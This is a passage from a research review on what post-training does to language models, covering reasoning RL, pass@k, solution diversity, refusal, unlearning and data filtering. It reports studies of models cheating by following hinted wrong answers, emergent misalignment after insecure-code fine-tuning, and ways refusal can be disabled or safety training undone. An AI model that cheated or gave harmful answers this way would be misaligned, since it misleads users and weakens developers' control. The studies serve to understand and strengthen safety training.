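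A model family with a public base version would allow a proper test. Researchers could convert the aligned model by Morris's method and measure how far its token probabilities are from the real base model's on text not used in the conversion. They could also compare how often each model gives particular answers to open-ended prompts. Training the real base model on the same FineWeb data would show how much of the remaining difference comes from that data. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the conversion on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, many of which have public base versions.

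## Exploratory reasoning before and after reinforcement learning

Post-training also changes how models work through problems. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought before they answer. These often contain exploratory reasoning, in which the model checks a result, backtracks from a failing argument or tries another approach. In a geometry problem, for example, it might set up coordinates, get a negative length, and start again with similar triangles.

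Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates exploratory reasoning, such as backtracking, or only makes it more frequent. They also disagree about whether this training narrows the range of solutions a model tries. The two issues are separate, since a base model could already backtrack and still lose some of its solutions in training.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

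Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs, each made up of a base model and a reasoning model built from it. Four of the reasoning models came from RL applied directly to the base model. Another four came from distillation, which is SFT on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, and one came from SFT followed by RL. The method has three steps:

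1. The reasoning model solves problems, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns, sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour. Another language model names the categories from example sentences.
2. The base model reads the reasoning model's text, and the researchers find the places where the two models predict different next tokens. For each category, they train a steering vector that moves the base model's prediction towards the reasoning model's. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply the vectors, and the base model's own weights stay fixed.
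3. The two models then work together as a hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. When they disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model the hybrid closed, averaged over three mathematics tests.

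| Size of model | RL | Distillation | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95% | – | – |
| 1.5B | 81% | −2% | – |
| 7B or 8B | 62% | −3% | – |
| 14B | – | 19% | – |
| 32B | 68% | 20% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of 76% for RL and 11% for SFT. The SFT figure matches their results only if it includes the model trained with both; the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already had, while distillation adds new ones.

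The best evidence for this comes from the 32-billion-parameter models, where the RL and distilled models share a base model and both solved at least 95% of a set of competition problems. The base model solved 61% of them. The hybrid solved 82% with guidance from the RL model and 66% with guidance from the distilled model. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is less fair, because the distilled model came from a base model specialised in mathematics and ended up far more accurate than the RL model.

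Controls on two of the RL pairs support the method. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap, compared with 20% to 28% when the program chose categories at random. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

However, the reasoning model may contribute more than timing. If it triggers a check just after an arithmetic slip, it in effect signals the error to the base model, and noticing errors is a large part of reasoning well. The low figures for distillation also come from failed steering attempts, which are weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have missed it.

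### A signal for backtracking without the behaviour

One of the distilled pairs with no recovery was Llama-3.1-8B and its version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had studied the same pair and measured backtracking directly in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*.

They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's traces, then ran both models over those traces. For each model, they took the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74.

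Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something at the points where backtracking was about to happen, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. This may explain why steering the Llama base model did not raise its accuracy in the later study, since the model had the signal but lacked the distillation that taught the reasoning model to backtrack in response.

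This evidence comes from a single model pair. The signal was also present in much of the text where no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Random noise also increased the use of "wait", though by less. Counting only two words would miss cases where the base model reconsidered its approach using different words.

### Accuracy gains that need no exploration

Accuracy can rise for simpler reasons than exploration, so closing an accuracy gap does not prove that a model has begun to explore. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and used RL to train only a steering vector at one layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full RL training. It mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised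 accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The same approach had a weaker effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Part of the gain from RL can come from answer format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, briefly trained a small Qwen model with RL that rewarded correct answers only if they appeared inside a required marker. The share of answers with the marker rose from 9% to 53%, while the share that were correct regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. By their estimate, steering the original model along the internal features that RL had strengthened recovered around 80% of RL's gain, but most of what it recovered was also due to format.

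Du and colleagues also put worked examples in the starting model's prompt. This raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 40% to 75%, almost the same as the 76% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On competition problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36% to 45%, well short of the RL-trained model's 61%. Prompting alone therefore achieved nearly all of RL's accuracy gain on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

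### Pass@k and the crossing curves

To find out whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve, researchers give it many attempts at each one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. The base model solves the easy ones 30% of the time and the hard ones 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 0.1%.

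| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 55% | 86% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 53% | 61% |

The RL-trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt because its small chance of solving each hard problem adds up over repeated attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute by reporting this pattern in real models. The paper compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The RL models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9% with 128 attempts. The same reversal appeared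 in programming and in problems with images, although most of those experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the RL models' solutions. They concluded that RL helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't extend its reasoning beyond the base model's limits. Distillation, by contrast, could expand the range of problems a model solved, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' results.

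The base models could also explore before RL, at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues picked out correct base-model solutions by hand from 2,048 attempts at the hardest questions in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. These solutions tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. Recent base models may, however, have learned some of this exploratory reasoning from reasoning traces in their pretraining data.

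### Lucky guesses, limited samples and selection

A high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The base model produces a wider variety of wrong arguments, which could lead it to the correct answer by chance more often. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) explain the crossing curves this way, arguing that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses.

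Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. The crossing in programming is stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

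The number of attempts also limits what pass@k can establish. In the worked example, the RL-trained model still solves hard problems once in a thousand attempts. Most of these problems go unsolved at k = 256, but about 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of solving any given one. Pass@k measures accessible support, meaning the outputs a model can produce within a set number of attempts, so a low score does not prove that the model has lost a solution. Yue and colleagues' main curves also use a temperature of 0.6 and discard the least likely tokens, which makes rare solutions even rarer.

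Selecting problems after seeing the results can also make chance differences look like differences in ability. Suppose RL changes nothing and both models solve a certain problem 1% of the time. With 64 attempts each, there is a 25% chance that only the base model solves it and a 25% chance that only the RL model does. A list of problems that "only one model can solve" will contain many such accidents. Running both models again on the listed problems would reveal them, as would comparing how many problems were gained and lost after RL.

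### Gains hidden by losses

An overall fall in pass@k can hide new abilities if a model learns to solve some problems but loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training makes such a fall likely. RL typically samples about eight answers to each training problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem cannot improve the score at large k, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers.

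This slightly overstates the case, because one success in eight attempts does not mean the true success rate is 1/8. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The argument still holds for most problems with an observed success.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of competition problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The drop in pass@256 therefore depends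 on which problems the training uses and how long it lasts.

Three related papers describe where the losses fall:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* predicts that they fall mainly on problems the base model solves rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that training can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one. At a 2% success rate, for example, eight attempts contain no correct answer 85% of the time.
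- *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) considers problems that the model once solved on every attempt and later began to fail. Its remedy is to review such problems periodically during training.
- *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that training only on hard problems could be enough to raise pass@k, but that prolonged training can make the model forget easier ones.

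### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but that its RL-trained version got right. When they drew 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

This shows that RL had made existing solutions more reliable on these problems, but the problems were not a demanding test. The base model's average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so most were problems it could often solve and had simply missed on one attempt. Although it could solve all 29, it might still be unable to solve up to about a tenth of such problems.

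In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with RL for 2,000 more steps, and its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Better formatting cannot explain the gain, but RL could also have raised single-attempt accuracy by making solutions the model could already produce more likely. They did not report whether the original model could solve the same problems with more attempts.

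RL may add more when a model has to act in several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches. In others, the second search depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. As a control, they tested the models without the tool on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. The table shows how many of the 100 problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

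| Kind of problem | Before RL | After RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), moved ahead at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

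The numbers are small, and the mathematics row shows how many problems can be gained or lost by chance. If RL had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search gives 10 problems gained and 2 lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A real gain is therefore likely but far from certain.

Zhai and colleagues define a capability gain as solving a problem that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. Failure in 64 attempts does not establish that the model could never solve it. They think RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had. If so, the original model could probably solve the extra questions too, but too rarely for a correct answer to appear in 64 attempts. RL would then have made those answers common enough to sample without creating a new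 strategy. The original model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not show whether RL restored something that earlier post-training had suppressed.

In the same study, SFT on expert search records for the same 200 questions lowered the number of dependent-search problems solved from 77 to 73. It also cut the average number of different search sequences in 64 attempts from 40.1 to 14.7, while RL raised it to 45.5. These results agree with the theoretical expectation that SFT is more likely than RL to remove variety. They also show that RL does not always narrow a model's approach.

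In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) obtained larger gains by giving the model some help. Common RL methods compare the answers within a group, so if every answer to a problem is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

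Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, so the models also lost about 38 they had previously solved. This imbalance is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

These gains do not show what RL can do alone, because the teacher's solutions supplied new information. But a few dozen solutions could hardly contain the methods for all 226 cases, so they may also have helped the models use knowledge they already had. At least three of the five starting models had already been post-trained. One of them, a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, solved only 15% of the easiest benchmark on its first attempt, compared with 50% for an older general-purpose Qwen model. This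 suggests that something about the test, such as a limit on answer length, lowered its score. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish within such a limit.

Together, the 2026 results contradict the claim that RL can never teach a model to solve problems that the starting model can't solve within a few hundred attempts. They are compatible with the weaker claim that short, ordinary RL on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the much longer training of leading models.

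### Fewer solutions to the same problem

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model has one way of solving it or many, so it can't detect the loss of alternative solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark that measures this loss. In each task, a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. In graph colouring, for example, the model must colour a set of connected points so that no two neighbours match, and each valid colouring counts as a different solution. In some arithmetic and algebra tasks, different routes to the same result count as different solutions.

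Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. This is 1 minus the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used, calculated over correct answers only. A model that divides its correct answers evenly between two colourings scores 0.5, and one that gives the same colouring in 95% of them scores 0.095. Because wrong answers don't count, making fewer mistakes doesn't by itself lower the score.

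d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL methods on five kinds of task, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On Python problems, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

Drawing more samples may not recover the alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered each problem 512 times. The Python problems had several hundred valid solutions on average, but the model produced only one to four of them. Its base model is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many it would have produced before post-training.

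According to the formula for the optimum of reward training, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the departure from this in practice to how training samples answers. A slightly more common solution appears more often, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still, while a rare solution almost stops receiving any. A solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers, so further training of the same kind is unlikely to bring it back.

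Re:Max prevents much of the loss of variety by storing one example of each correct solution the model finds during training and rehearsing all of them equally. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions as ordinary RL and raised pass@8 by 90%. Accuracy and variety can therefore improve together. But the method preserves only solutions the model finds during training, and it does not repair a model that has already collapsed.

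### Can the trained model recover solutions that only its base model finds?

None of these studies took solutions that only the base model found and tried to bring them back in the trained model, and no other published study seems to have done so. The crossing curves show that some solutions became rarer, but not whether training hid or removed them.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature can expose more solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. Using prefilled text, Kim and No showed that tuned models can solve most problems from openings they would almost never choose. But neither group examined solutions that the trained model had lost and the base model still had.

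A direct test could begin with problems that the base model solves in, say, 1% of attempts and the trained model never solves in a thousand. Researchers would need to draw fresh samples to rule out problems that were selected by chance, and to check that the base model's reasoning is sound. They could then see whether the trained model solves the problems at a higher temperature, when asked for several different approaches, or after light fine-tuning on unrelated problems.

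Prefilling would be an especially informative test. Researchers would give both models the first few sentences of a correct base-model solution and let each model finish it many times. Because the opening reveals part of the solution, the trained model's success rate would mean little unless compared with the base model's rate from the same opening. If the two rates were similar, the trained model would have kept the ability to carry out the approach and lost only the tendency to begin it. If the trained model failed much more often, researchers would next test whether it could catch up with less training than a model that never had the ability.

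## Does safety training delete behaviours?

Developers also use post-training to make models safer. They train models to refuse harmful requests, for example, or to stop cheating. When the unwanted behaviour stops appearing, people often say that training has removed it, but they may mean any of three things:

- The model no longer does it by default.
- Nobody can make the model do it cheaply.
- The model no longer holds the knowledge or internal machinery that the behaviour depends on.

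Ordinary sampling can show only that a model's default behaviour has changed. To support the claim that training made the old behaviour harder to elicit, researchers must try to bring it back. If they claim that training removed the underlying knowledge and mechanisms, they must also compare the model with one that never had the behaviour.

A refusal is not evidence that a model could answer the question. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical words and phrases from a model's pretraining data, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered data and given the same refusal training, although it had learned little about medicine.

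### Refusal in base models

Models already refuse some harmful requests before safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models made from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some refusals. A base model that doesn't refuse may write nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

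They then computed a steering vector for refusal from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding the chat model's vector to the base model's activations produced more refusals, and cancelling it almost eliminated them. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism these base models already had. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis also had a related meaning in base models.

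The exception was LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT. The base model still refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and cancelling the vector did not stop them. Chat training may have added a new mechanism to this model. LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models, which could explain the difference.

The newer models may not be pure base models. Readers of the article pointed out that the developers of Gemma 2 had filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data, and that the pretraining data for Qwen's next generation included instruction-following examples. Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused only 13% of the requests. So some refusal occurs without any safety training, but the 48% figure may partly reflect safety measures that developers had moved into pretraining.

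In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three other base models for the neurons that produce refusals. The models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. In each model, the search found a set of less than 1% of the neurons, and with all the others disabled, the model refused every harmful request. Disabling this set instead raised the rate of harmful answers on another test from 33–48% to about 90%, while disabling the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

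The search looked for neurons that could produce refusals on their own, and a set that produced refusals to every prompt would also score 100%. The effect of disabling the neurons is therefore better evidence that the base models used them. Separate searches of the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26%, so refusal does not depend on a single circuit. The sets also changed gradually between checkpoints during safety training, which suggests that training does more than amplify a fixed mechanism.

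These results are about where refusal comes from, so they cannot show whether an aligned model has kept the ability to give harmful answers. But they make deletion less necessary as an explanation, because training could raise refusals from 48% to 90% by strengthening a response that competes with compliance, while leaving the ability to comply intact.

### Does a misaligned model return to its base state?

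Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning aligned models to write insecure code made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) proposes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that such training erodes alignment, so that the base model's behaviour returns, rather than teaching the model anything new.

Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the aligned model, and a misaligned model made by training the aligned one on insecure code. The base and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to the words of a harmful reply, while the aligned model assigned much lower ones. Giordani also measured activations along the line from the base model's average activation to the aligned model's. The misaligned model's activations were close to the aligned model's in the early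 layers and moved towards the base model's in deeper layers.

This resemblance is weak evidence of reversion. Suppose the base model is at 0 on this line and the aligned model is at 10. A misaligned model at 3 appears to have mostly reverted, but it could also have moved 20 units in a direction the line does not measure, which would put it further from the base model than the aligned model is. Giordani also measured this on the insecure code, which the misaligned model had trained on, so the results may reflect familiarity with that code.

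Betley and colleagues also found that training on the same code did not cause misalignment if the requests gave an educational reason for writing it. Giordani found that requests with and without that reason produced different and sometimes opposing training signals for identical code. The model was therefore responding to the apparent intent of the request. This is compatible with erosion, but also with the model learning to act as a malicious assistant.

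Giordani did not fine-tune the base model on the same insecure code. Doing so would show how much harmful behaviour the code produces in a model that was never aligned. Researchers could also compare how often the base and misaligned models give harmful answers to many prompts in the same format. If the misaligned model gave harmful answers more often, reversion could not be the whole explanation.

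The training data contained insecure code but no harmful conversations, so under either explanation the aligned model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to write harmful answers. Its earlier training had changed its default behaviour without removing that knowledge.

### Traces of earlier training

A model can behave as it originally did without having returned to its original state. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave base models a short warm-up on instructions, then taught them a behaviour, reversed it with opposing examples, and taught it again. The reversal quickly brought scores back to about their original level, however long the first round of teaching had lasted.

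The third stage used models whose scores had returned close to the original level. Models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was giving safe answers, giving misaligned answers, or writing positive or negative film reviews. The reversed models had therefore kept something from the first stage that did not show in their scores. A model that seems to have lost its safety training, or to have been repaired after misalignment, may still have traces of the earlier training.

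Huang and colleagues also link the durability of safety training to the variety of a model's answers. In a simplified version of their theory, the model's existing distribution contributes the following to the change in its safety during further SFT, up to a scale factor:

(1 − s)·C(unsafe) − s·C(safe)

Here s is the probability that the answer will turn out safe. C(safe) is the collision probability of the next token among safe answers, and C(unsafe) is the same for unsafe answers. A negative total moves the model away from safety. Suppose s = 0.9 and C(unsafe) = 0.1. If safe answers nearly always begin with the same word and C(safe) = 0.8, the total is −0.71. If they are more varied and C(safe) = 0.2, it is only −0.17. The new training data adds its own effect.

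To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when it used ordinary instructions. The experiment did not directly measure the quantities in the formula, but it suggests that a model with only one way of refusing may return to its old behaviour more easily.

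### Durable suppression

Developers usually train a model further after correcting a fault, so a correction needs to last. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave models a known fault, trained them to stop, and then measured how much of the fault returned.

One fault was cheating on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, the model followed the hint. The researchers tried to suppress this with SFT on correct answers, reinforcement learning, and a new method called PEARL. PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through a bad one, so the model practises recovering from mistakes.

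The table shows how often a hint made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b change a correct answer to the suggested wrong one. The original model did this 26.1% of the time, and the deliberately faulty version 70.3%.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | After 2,000 new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
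| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

After ordinary training, the fault rate rose only about 8% of the way back to the faulty model's rate with SFT, and about 3% with PEARL. It stayed below the original model's 26.1% with all three methods. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new cheating examples.

The other fault was emergent misalignment from insecure code, which made 29.5% of gpt-oss-20b's answers harmful. Suppression lowered the share to 3.8% with SFT and 1.0% with PEARL, and ordinary reasoning training hardly changed it. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the share rose to 14.8% for the SFT model but stayed below 2% for the PEARL model.

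These results show that suppression can durably change a model's default behaviour and make a fault hard to restore with the kinds of training tested. He and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results do not show whether suppression removed the mechanisms behind the faults. They also added the faults through brief fine-tuning, and behaviour learned throughout pretraining may be harder to suppress.

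These results show no sign that the suppressed models relearned cheating unusually fast. Training on about 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, had raised the original model's cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. After suppression, training on 2,000 cheating examples raised the rate only to between 22% and 36%. The comparison is rough because the suppressed models started from lower rates and the training settings may have differed. Suppression may also have taught the models a competing habit of ignoring hints, which would slow relearning even if they were still able to cheat.

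### When reasoning training hides safety behaviour

Training for other purposes can suppress safe behaviour too. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in one test, and an 8-billion-parameter model to 33%. The most effective of three safety prompts cut these rates to 23% and 17%, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 11 points in both models.

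The researchers then disabled weights that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. Both models became clearly safer, while disabling a random 20% of their neurons had no such effect. Using the pruned models as a guide, they trained small adapters to restore safe responses to harmful requests. They report that this greatly improved safety in four reasoning models without harming their reasoning. They conclude that reasoning training had masked the original safety mechanisms, not removed them.

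Li and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the reasoning models could still refuse, but it is less clear that this ability came from earlier safety training. They note that the R1-distilled models did not start from aligned models, so the surviving mechanism may be the weak refusal that base models learn in pretraining, or something learned from R1's answers. A safety prompt can also work simply because the model follows instructions. Pruning is better evidence because it adds no new weights, but the researchers used safety examples to choose which weights to keep. They built those examples from AdvBench, one of the two tests they used to measure the improvement.

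A model can have an intact safety mechanism and still not act on it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how well the activations of 14 models separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Models with clearer separation tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate, at −0.55. One altered model separated the two kinds very clearly and still complied with nearly every harmful request. Safe behaviour also depends on how the rest of the network uses this distinction.

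### Unlearning and filtered pretraining data

Safety training mainly changes how a model responds, while unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals that researchers often group together as unlearning. Untraining undoes the effect of particular examples. A model that never saw those examples may still handle them well, because it learned from similar ones. Strict unlearning aims to remove a whole concept or behaviour, so it is judged against a model that never saw any instance of it. Showing that training has deleted a behaviour requires this stricter comparison.

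Most unlearned models seem not to have deleted the content they were trained to forget. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), they tend to recover it when fine-tuned on harmless text. That text does not contain the content, so the models must have kept it.

Filtering the pretraining data produces the right comparison model, because the model is never trained on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the models' general abilities did not suffer.

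The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that had received circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Both approaches greatly reduced knowledge of the topic, and circuit breaking was slightly more effective on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the topic did not change. The circuit-breaking model therefore still contained knowledge that the filtered models lacked, although both had seemed to lack it before fine-tuning.

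The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topic. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that is more than ten times what post-training safeguards could withstand. But the filtered models could still use information that appeared in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to understand and apply them.

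Three other experiments measured how much text a model needed to relearn a removed topic. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, as did Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. All three experiments tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations towards a random vector when it processes text on the unwanted topic. The table shows how much fine-tuning text each model needed to predict text on the topic as well as an unfiltered model. Amounts are multiples of the amount needed after document filtering.

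| Method | Shilov and colleagues, 254M parameters | Rathi and Radford, 1.8B | Glarou and Jaggi, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.5, on top of filtering |
| Filtering documents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hiding individual words | – | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Localising the topic, then deleting it | 1.08 | – | – |
| Suppression during pretraining | – | – | 20.4 |

The figures for unlearning in the first two studies are close to the ratio c/c₀, the training needed to restore knowledge divided by the training needed to teach it. Shilov and colleagues' unlearned model needed 13 million tokens to regain the knowledge, and their filtered model needed 85 million to learn it, so most of the knowledge was hidden. The ratio depends on the comparison model. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model seems to have kept most of its medical knowledge when compared with the model trained without medical words, but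 much less when compared with the model trained on filtered documents, which had probably learned some medicine from the documents that remained.

Initial scores would have been misleading here as well. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model at first predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but it improved almost immediately once fine-tuning began.

The number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up also depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi's model needed only about 100,000, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can get better at this partly by learning the articles' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required specific facts.

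### Evidence that training can remove knowledge

The best evidence for removal comes from Shilov and colleagues' localisation method. They reserved a few neurons and attention heads for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those parts, and the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens to recover, the same as a model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology and related subjects. c/c₀ is therefore about 1, which meets the definition of removed.

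The researchers had prepared for this deletion from the start of pretraining, whereas ordinary safety training has no reserved part of the model to erase. The model was also small. The experiment shows that a model can be trained so that knowledge can be removed later, but it does not show that current assistants have lost anything this way.

Ordinary training could also remove a behaviour if it continued long enough, since nothing in the SFT objective preserves the old behaviour. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined a series of models whose weights lay between those of an original model and an unlearned one. As the weights approached those of the unlearned model, the ability to repeat the unwanted text word for word declined before knowledge of its content did. Light training might therefore only suppress a behaviour, while heavier training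 begins to remove it. But these results are based on the models' outputs, so without recovery tests, the later decline could be more thorough suppression.

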